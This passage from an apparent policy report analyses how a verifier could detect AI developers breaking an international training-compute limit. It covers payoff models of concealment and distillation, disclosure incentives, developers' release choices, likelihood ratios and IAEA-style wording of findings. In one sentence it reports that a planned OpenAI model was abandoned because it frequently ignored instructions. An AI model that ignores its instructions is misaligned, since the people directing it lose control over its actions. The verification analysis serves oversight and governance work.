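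Better forensic tests that work only on released models could reduce what the verifier sees. Suppose the chance of detecting a violation in a released model started at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Releasing would have a payoff of 6, so the developer would publish its oversized model. If better tests raised the chance to 0.5, that payoff would fall to 0, and the developer would publish a distilled model instead. It would still break the limit by training the large model, but the verifier would no longer have that model's weights.

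### What the example assumes

A 0.5 chance of detecting a violation in a released model is optimistic for a cap on training compute, since no tested method infers training compute from weights. The verifier would need another lead, such as a model far more capable than its declared compute suggests. That chance is more plausible for a rule about which models a developer may copy or distil.

The value of 4 for internal use may be too low. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable". He also expects that once AI systems can improve themselves, any developer that doesn't give its system substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. In the example, keeping the model internal would beat distilling if the value of internal use rose above 6. At a value of 10, the verifier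 would need a detection rate above 0.45, three times the earlier threshold, to make complying more attractive.

The example assumes that compliant developers are never punished. If the verifier wrongly punished them 10% of the time, complying would have a payoff of 1 − 2 = −1. Releasing the oversized model, with a payoff of 0, would then be the best choice even with better detection. The same is true for any rate of wrongful punishment above 5%. Rawat and colleagues' distillation test matched 5 of 19 student models to the wrong teacher when the real teacher was new to the test, so a verifier that punished developers on such a match alone could easily exceed 5%.

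The formula also treats a 20% chance of losing 20 as equivalent to a certain loss of 4. A company that could not survive the penalty would probably be more cautious. A powerful state might expect a penalty of only 5. Releasing the model would then have a payoff of 7.5, and the state would have little reason to hide it. Both would act on the chance of detection they expect, which may be far from the true one.

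The risk of detection also accumulates over time. If an internal model has a 10% chance of being detected each year, independently of other years, the chance over five years is 41%. That may not deter a developer that expects to get most of the model's value in the first few months.

#### After the limit has been broken

After the training run, the developer can comply only by reporting the violation and giving up the model. If a reported violation carries the full penalty, reporting has a payoff of 1 − 20 = −19, and the developer would do better to release the model and risk detection.

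A lower penalty for developers that report themselves would help only if detection were also good. With the original chances of detection, even a full pardon would leave reporting with a payoff of 1, compared with 4 for distilling. With better detection, reporting would be the better choice if the reduced penalty were below 1, a twentieth of the full amount. But with a penalty that low, a developer could break the limit, use the model for a few months and then confess.

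### Paying to avoid detection

Raising the penalty looks cheaper than improving detection. With the original chances of detection, any penalty above 35 makes complying the best choice. Economists have long known the general argument that, because inspections cost money and fines cost little to impose, authorities could inspect rarely and punish heavily.

In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) adds that offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. Because of those costs, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

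Suppose the developer in the example could reduce the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.05 by spending 4 on hiding the link between the distilled model and its teacher.

| Choice | Payoff with a penalty of 20 | Payoff with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Distil without hiding the link | 4 | −2 |
| Distil and pay to hide it | 3 | 1.5 |
| Comply | 1 | 1 |

At a penalty of 20, hiding the violation costs the developer more than it saves. Raising the penalty to 50 leads the developer to pay to hide the violation rather than comply, which cuts the verifier's chance of finding it to a quarter of what it was.

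A penalty above 60 would make complying the best choice again, if the developer believed it would have to pay. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and a government may refuse to ruin its leading AI developer over a breach that a foreign verifier discovered.

Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that the cost of avoiding the law includes lost opportunities for productive activity, which are difficult to observe. In the example, a developer that keeps its model internal gives up 6 of the 10 units it could have earned by releasing it. Technical disguises have drawbacks too. Disguising the power rhythm of training nearly doubled the compute used in Kimpson and colleagues' small trial, and hiding a student model's first teacher behind a weaker second one can make the student less capable.

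Countermeasures that raise these costs can deter violations even if they don't improve a verifier's chance of seeing through the disguise. If hiding the link cost 5 instead of 4, the developer's payoff at a penalty of 50 would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the developer would comply.

Malik's objection to very high fines doesn't apply in every situation:

- If hiding has no effect on detection, nobody will pay for it, and a higher fine causes no extra hiding.
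- If hiding is nearly free, developers will hide at any penalty, so lowering the fine won't stop them.
- If the fine is high and credible enough that nobody breaks the rule, there is nothing to hide.
- If one violation could cause a catastrophe, governments may accept a great deal of wasteful hiding in return for slightly better compliance.

Malik also finds that avoidance costs can make it worthwhile to screen potential offenders when deterring every offence would cost too much. An AI agreement could apply this by licensing a few training runs above the limit for developers that accept continuous inspection. A developer with an unusually strong reason to train a large model could then do so legally instead of hiding it.

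### When silence invites suspicion

A developer might refuse to say how it trained its models. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyse sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. The same reasoning suggests that developers with nothing to hide will disclose their training figures to avoid suspicion.

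Suppose five developers used 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for their largest runs, and the limit is 10 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The verifier knows the five figures but not which belongs to whom, and each developer can prove its own figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, the verifier's best guess for each is the average, 8. The developers at 2, 4 and 6 therefore disclose to show that they used less. The average of the remaining two is 14, so the developer at 8 discloses as well. The verifier then knows that the only silent developer used 20 and broke the limit. Economists call this unravelling.

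It depends on developers being able to prove their figures. If they can only state them, the developer that used 20 will claim 8. Weights alone can't prove how much training compute a developer used, so developers would need records that a verifier could check.

Disclosure also has to do the developer little harm. In the example, the developer at 2 gains the most from disclosing, because doing so lowers the verifier's estimate by 6. If the developers regarded possible lawsuits or help to competitors as worse than raising the verifier's estimate by 7, none of the five would disclose. The verifier would go on assuming 8 for each, which is below the limit, so honest developers that keep their figures secret for commercial reasons would protect a dishonest one.

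Honest developers may also worry about what the verifier will do with their answers. A developer that proves it used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might attract extra inspections because that figure is close to the limit. If honest answers regularly led to new demands, these developers would have more reason to stay silent.

The biggest obstacle with unreleased models is that the verifier may not know there is anything to disclose. A car buyer can be suspicious of a seller who won't state the mileage, because every car has one, but a company that never mentions internal models may not have any. If 5 out of 100 silent companies have an undeclared model, a verifier who knows only that a company is silent has to put the chance that it has one at just 5%.

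An agreement could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to answer questions, so that refusing to give a training figure for a known model would itself be a violation. Verifiers would then have to infer less from a developer's silence. The requirement would not help if a developer falsely said it had no other models.

The freedom to choose which results to disclose can also affect what developers train. A developer that can keep a bad result private and publish a good one has less to lose from a risky training run. A duty to report every run, including failures, would weaken the incentive to attempt such runs.

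### Why Meta closed and reopened its models

Meta has changed direction twice since 2025. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks (Fortune, 2025).

Press accounts give more commercial reasons for Meta's shift to a closed model. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, the poor reception of Llama 4 forced Meta to rethink its strategy. CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future* (2026) reports that late in 2025 the company began to focus on a closed model, Spark, to compete with the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights.

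In August 2026 Meta began publishing weights again with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it had not yet published. In an essay on the day of the release, Zuckerberg argues that spreading capable AI widely stops any one company, government or AI system from gaining too much power. He also expects widely used models to make computer systems safer, since more people can find and fix flaws, and he wants American open models to be the best in the world.

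On 15 October Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate licence to sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

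For 66 days, Glimmer's weights were public while its teacher's were not. This resembles the third choice in the payoff example, but there was no training limit to evade, and Meta had an ordinary reason for distilling, since Glimmer can run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card and the larger model can't. Meta also named the teacher in its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). A verifier shouldn't treat the release of a distilled model as a sign of concealment unless the developer has hidden or misstated where the model came from.

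The two releases could also help researchers test forensic methods, because Meta has documented that Glimmer was distilled from Muse Spark. Distillation within one company is the hardest case for methods that compare writing styles. Researchers could check whether such a method identifies Muse Spark, rather than another Meta model, as Glimmer's teacher. Muse Spark's extra safety training may make this harder, because the public version could write differently from the version that taught Glimmer.

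In his essay, Zuckerberg describes leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves as "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power. But in September he said of Meta, "It's not that everything we do is open source either," according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

### OpenAI, Mistral and Chinese developers

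The reasons OpenAI gave in 2026 for limiting releases were its models' capabilities and their failure to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company required stronger safeguards to release GPT-6 Astra because the model can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions.

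A day after OpenAI announced that decision, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a less powerful model at one-fifth of Astra's price. The timing and price don't establish that OpenAI distilled the abandoned model into GPT-6.1 Sol, though an outsider might suspect it. Companies often sell a smaller model beside their best one, and GPT-6.1 Sol could have been distilled from a different model or not distilled at all.

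OpenAI has published the weights of some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, but has kept its flagship models closed. Mistral has also published some models, although the 2025 transparency index counted it as closed because of its flagship model. Companies like these appear to decide model by model, so labeling a company "open" or "closed" does not reliably show which of its models a verifier will be able to examine.

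Chinese developers publish more of their strongest models. Business Standard names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as open-weight models that rival the best American systems. DeepSeek's licences let other companies host its models and charge for access without the revenue limit that Meta imposes.

Openness can bring these companies customers. As CNN explains, a developer that gives businesses the technology for their products may become indispensable to them. This fits To Vima's report that Chinese companies intend to export their open models. Both are outside accounts of what the companies gain and don't establish why any particular company published a model.

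The US government has given developers a small incentive to publish model weights. Business Standard reports that in August the Trump administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety checks. A developer could therefore avoid the checks by publishing its weights, which would expose the model to more forensic examination by others. The exemption probably has little effect on that decision, since a developer could also decline the checks.

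### The EU's exemptions for open models

Developers also have an incentive to publish model weights under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 53(2), a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. The developer must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

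A verifier gains the weights from this arrangement but may lose the developer's record of training tokens and compute. That record might be more useful than the weights for checking a compute cap.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so it does little for developers of the largest models. It can be difficult for an outsider to tell whether a model exceeds this threshold. For example, Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so by the formula 6*ND*, its training would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement gives the parameter count but not the number of training tokens or the training compute.

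Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify as free and open source even if it were below the threshold, because Meta restricts its commercial use. Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify, because Meta published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The exemption may encourage some developers to publish smaller models, but Meta doesn't mention it in its essay or its October announcement. Writing documentation also costs little compared with the revenue a company could lose by giving away a model it might have sold. The exemption is more likely to influence a developer that already had reasons to publish.

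### Lawsuits, export controls and missing details

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide where their training data came from, as Wan and colleagues argue. But the motive alone doesn't establish how much the lawsuits changed developers' behavior. Measuring that would require comparing the same developers before and after the first lawsuits, or comparing developers that faced very different legal risks.

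Lawsuits can explain only part of the secrecy, since companies also withhold parameter counts and training compute. Meta has its own interest in weaker rules on data. Zuckerberg writes that American developers face many restrictions on training data that foreign developers avoid, and he wants the government to reduce them. He presents the restrictions as a problem for building good open models, not as a reason for keeping data sources secret.

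Publishing weights doesn't remove the legal risk, and may increase it. Weights can contain memorised passages, and outsiders have unlimited time to look for them. If forensic methods became better at identifying training data, a developer worried about lawsuits might stop publishing weights as well as lists of sources. This could happen without any agreement on AI, since plaintiffs could use the same tests.

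Export controls create a similar incentive to hide hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer that had obtained restricted chips would have reason not to name them. Zuckerberg supports these controls and believes they have slowed foreign developers.

Export controls can't explain why American companies, which can buy the chips legally, also don't disclose their training hardware. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open names chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia that can run the model, but not the chips Meta trained it on. In the 2025 transparency index, closed developers, most of them American, scored lower on this subject than the open-weight group, which included Alibaba and DeepSeek. Export controls may have made individual Chinese companies more secretive, but these scores suggest that competition or neglect affects the industry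 more.

A missing hardware section therefore does not by itself show that a Chinese developer is hiding restricted chips, because the developer might be omitting the same information as its American competitors. The omission would justify asking which chips were used, and a verifier could find out from purchase records or a visit to the data centre.

### Has any developer cited forensic scrutiny?

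In its August essay and October announcement, Meta does not cite forensic scrutiny as a reason for publishing or withholding models. OpenAI did not include it among its reasons for restricting Astra and abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra. Other developers may have cited it, since these two American companies are a small part of the industry.

The companies' explanations also do not show how they would behave under an agreement, because exceeding an international training limit carries no penalty today. When *P* is zero in the payoff example, the chance of detection makes no difference, and releasing the model has the highest payoff, 10. Companies that withhold models today must therefore have other reasons, such as competition, the risk of misuse or the cost of serving customers.

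A developer that did fear detection would also be unlikely to say so, because admitting that an examiner might discover how it trained a model would invite an investigation. It could more respectably say that the model is too dangerous to release. Public explanations are therefore less reliable as evidence of reasons a company would prefer to hide than of those it is willing to defend.

Distillation may be the first area where the risk of detection visibly changes what developers release. Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and asks the United States to rethink its policies on it. If governments began to punish unauthorised distillation, tests that identify a model's teacher would give some developers a reason to withhold token likelihoods or weights. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open permits distillation, so a match with that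 model would not by itself suggest wrongdoing.

Zuckerberg also proposes that leading developers share intermediate checkpoints with the government during training, so that officials can repair security flaws before a model's release. At least one large company, Meta, is therefore willing to argue publicly for early outside access to unreleased models. But he proposes sharing checkpoints with the company's own government, in a way that avoids delaying releases, and not with a foreign verifier that could penalise Meta for what it found.

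If an agreement came into force, researchers could measure its effect by comparing developers it covered with similar ones it didn't. Suppose the share of new models with published weights fell from 60% to 40% among covered developers and from 60% to 50% among the others. The extra fall of ten percentage points among covered developers would be a first estimate of the agreement's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers would also need to know how many models each developer trained to tell whether covered developers had trained fewer large models or had only stopped publishing them.

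## Combining the evidence into a finding

A verifier that has tested a developer's released models and checked its chips and power use has to combine the results into one finding. If every result is clean, the verifier has to estimate how much less likely it now is that the developer trained a model it did not declare.

### The likelihood ratio

The answer depends on how often the same clean result would turn up with and without a hidden run. The likelihood ratio is

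*LR* = *P*(result, if an undeclared run exists) / *P*(result, if none exists)

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally probable whether or not there is a hidden run, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence against one.

Statisticians also call such a ratio a Bayes factor. Fowlie's *an attempt at a zero shot ai disriminator* proposes one for homework answers. The numerator is the probability a language model gives the text when it sees only the question, and the denominator is the probability it gives when it is also instructed to write like a high-school student. This ratio is informative about real students only if the model imitates them well. Similarly, a verifier needs a realistic picture of how a cheating developer would behave.

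To apply the ratio, the verifier converts its starting probability, or prior, into odds by dividing the prior by one minus the prior. A prior of 10% gives odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The verifier then multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

| Evidence | Probability if an undeclared run exists | Probability if none exists | Ratio | Chance of an undeclared run afterwards |
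|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| Clean forensic results on released models | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Clean chip and power accounting | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 3.4% |

All the inputs, including the prior, are assumed. The forensic figures could arise if the tests pass 95% of the time when there is nothing to find and 45% of the time when a hidden run has left a trace in a released model, and if one hidden run in ten leaves such a trace. The chance of a clean result despite a hidden run is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.90.

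Under those assumptions, even perfect tests of released models would lower the probability only to 9.1%, because nine in ten hidden runs leave nothing for them to detect. Accounting alone would lower it to 3.6%, compared with 3.4% for accounting and forensics together.

Failed checks also have likelihood ratios. Developers with hidden runs would fail the accounting 70% of the time and honest developers 10%, a ratio of 7. If the forensic results were clean but the accounting failed, the probability of a hidden run would rise to 42%. That would justify an urgent inspection, but on these figures an innocent explanation would still be more likely.

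### Changing the assumptions

The least certain input is probably the 0.30 chance that chip and power accounting misses a hidden run, which depends on where the developer would train. In a known data centre, the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated went undetected by their power test about one time in seven after a day. At a concealed site the chance of a miss must be much higher, and 0.80 is a guess. If three quarters of violators used known data centres and the rest used concealed sites, the overall chance of a miss would be about 0.30.

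The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Final probability of an undeclared run |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 3.4% |
| Prior of 1% | 0.3% |
| Prior of 30% | 11.9% |
| Prior of 50% | 24.0% |
| Half of violators use a concealed site | 5.2% |
| All violators use a concealed site | 8.6% |
| The run needs only 100 chips, and the accounting misses it 85% of the time | 9.0% |

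A well-informed violator would choose the concealed site, so 8.6% may be more realistic than 3.4% for a capable state. As the last row shows, a verifier should decide what size of run it is looking for before assigning any probabilities, because the same clean accounting is fairly good evidence against a run like model E's in the earlier example but almost no evidence against one like model F's.

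### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the results before it. The second ratio should use the probability of the second result *given the first*, both with and without a hidden run.

Suppose the verifier checks job logs and then energy totals, using the developer's own list of chips for both. A clean result on either check alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.33. If the verifier treats the two checks as independent and includes the forensic result, the probability of a hidden run falls to 1.2%. But a developer that left a building off the list would pass both checks for the same reason. Once the logs are clean, the energy totals might also be clean 95% of the time with a hidden run and 98% without one. The second ratio would then be 0.97, and the probability of a hidden run would be 3.3%.

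Treating clean forensic tests as independent is the same mistake on a larger scale. Tests on released models can detect a hidden run only if it influenced one of those models. If it didn't, every test will be clean, however many are run. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten clean tests, each 0.95, would lower the probability of a hidden run from 10% to 6.1%, which overstates the evidence.

Evidence can also enter through the prior. If the verifier set the prior at 10% because of a tip from an employee, it has already counted the tip.

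The remedy is to look for evidence that would exist even if the declaration were false. Tracking chips from the factory doesn't rely on the developer's list. Baker and colleagues point out that chip tracking and whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer split its training among fairly small clusters. They also suggest borrowing design information verification from the IAEA, so that inspectors could check that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Such a check tests the list itself, so it should have its own ratio.

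### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The IAEA states its annual conclusions in words, without probabilities. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) covers 189 states with agreements in force, and the wording depends on what inspectors had the right to examine and had finished evaluating.

| Position of the state | Number | Conclusion for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 74 | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
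| Safeguards agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Safeguards agreement only | 45 | The same, for declared material only |
| Agreement covering particular items | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary agreement | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

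The broad conclusion in the first row rests on three findings. Inspectors found no indication of the diversion of declared material, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA had made only the first two findings for the 62 states in the second row.

The finding about undeclared production at declared sites appears in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2022* (2023) but not in the statement for 2021. An AI verifier would also need such a finding, to cover secret runs in known data centres.

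Inspectors still watch for signs of hidden activity in the 45 states without an additional protocol, and the IAEA would report any they found. But the agency says that without the protocol's extra access, it cannot give "credible assurance" that no such activity exists. Its conclusion about those states therefore does not cover hidden activity, even when it has seen nothing suspicious.

The evaluation behind the broad conclusion can take years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, for 2025, 75 states had the broad conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation.

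#### When the agency cannot conclude

The IAEA says it drew no conclusion for 15 states in 2024 because they still had an outdated agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Such an agreement suspends both the duty to file an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. An AI agreement that exempted small developers from reporting would put its verifier in the same position, and the verifier could honestly record only "no conclusion" for those developers.

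Losing access can also stop the IAEA from drawing a conclusion it used to draw. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. A confidential report seen by the Associated Press stated that the agency "cannot verify" whether Iran had suspended enrichment. Neither statement is an accusation that Iran was secretly enriching uranium.

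The reason access was lost also matters. As the European Union noted, Ukraine did not receive the broad conclusion for 2025 because of conditions outside its control, and the agency saw no sign of a proliferation concern.

When inspectors find something, the wording of the finding depends on the strength of the evidence. The head of the IAEA told its board without qualification that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, because they had the samples. In Syria, where the suspected building had been destroyed in 2007, the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor Syria should have declared.

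### Wordings for AI findings

An AI verifier could use a similar set of statements, each with its own evidence.

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Model A matches its declaration in parameter count and ancestry." | A's weights, proof that they are A's, and the weights of any suspected ancestor |
| "Training records support the declared compute of model A." | Deposited checkpoints, re-run segments and an independent count of the computing |
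| "The verifier found no indication of undeclared training at declared data centres." | Chip lists, job logs and power readings from every declared site for the whole period, with all discrepancies resolved |
| "The verifier found no indication of undeclared training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the country." | All of the above, plus chip tracking, a search for hidden sites with a right to enter them, and a safe way for staff to report |
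| "The developer very likely trained an undeclared model." | Several independent results that the developer has had a chance to explain |
| "The verifier cannot conclude whether undeclared training took place." | A list of what the verifier requested, what it did not receive and why |

Scher sorts 28 verification mechanisms by target, with separate groups for covert projects, declared organisations and declared chips. A drafter can use the same groups to check the scope of a finding. If all the evidence comes from declared organisations and chips, the finding should not mention the country as a whole.

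"Very likely" needs an agreed meaning. If it means at least 90%, a verifier starting from a 10% probability needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81. In the example, failed accounting (a ratio of 7) and a failed forensic test (a ratio of 2) together raise the probability to only 61%, which is too low to count as "very likely". An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the parties to an AI agreement settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. They could define terms like "very likely" at the same time, before anyone knows which country a definition will disadvantage.

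### Common drafting errors

The worst error is to report "no indication" when nobody looked. A verifier that received only the weights of models A to D could truthfully report no indication of undeclared training, but most readers would take this as reassurance about models E and F. Whenever a verifier reports "no indication", it should also describe its search and give the smallest training run that the search would probably have detected.

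The finding should also state the limits of a nationwide search. A search of satellite images that finds nothing can't by itself support a claim about runs just above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because a concealed site of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out could finish such a run in about a month.

Readers tend to misread "consistent with" as "confirms". A's weights are consistent with the declared 15 trillion training tokens, but they are equally consistent with 30 trillion. The drafter should either name the alternatives that the test excluded or leave the phrase out.

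A finding that "all models passed" should state how many models the verifier knows of. It should also give the test dates, since a developer may have changed a model the week after the test.

Publishing "3.4%" would make a set of assumptions look like a measurement, and rival governments would not agree on the prior. The verifier could instead publish the combined ratio, with the reasoning behind each input. In the example the ratio is 0.32, so the odds of a hidden run fall to about a third of what they were. A government that started with a 1% probability of a hidden run would end at 0.3%, and one that started at 30% would end at 11.9%, but both could check the same calculation.

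For the developer with six models, a finding that avoids these errors might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June, the verifier examined the weights of models A, C and D and the token likelihoods of model B. The parameter counts of A, C and D match the declaration, and no test contradicted the declared ancestry of any of the four models. The verifier re-ran 60 randomly chosen segments of each model's training and found none false. It found no sign of undeclared training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in chip records and power readings from the two declared data centres. The verifier did not search for other sites and draws no conclusion about them.

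If an employee revealed in July that the developer had trained E at a third site, the verifier would not have to withdraw any of these sentences.
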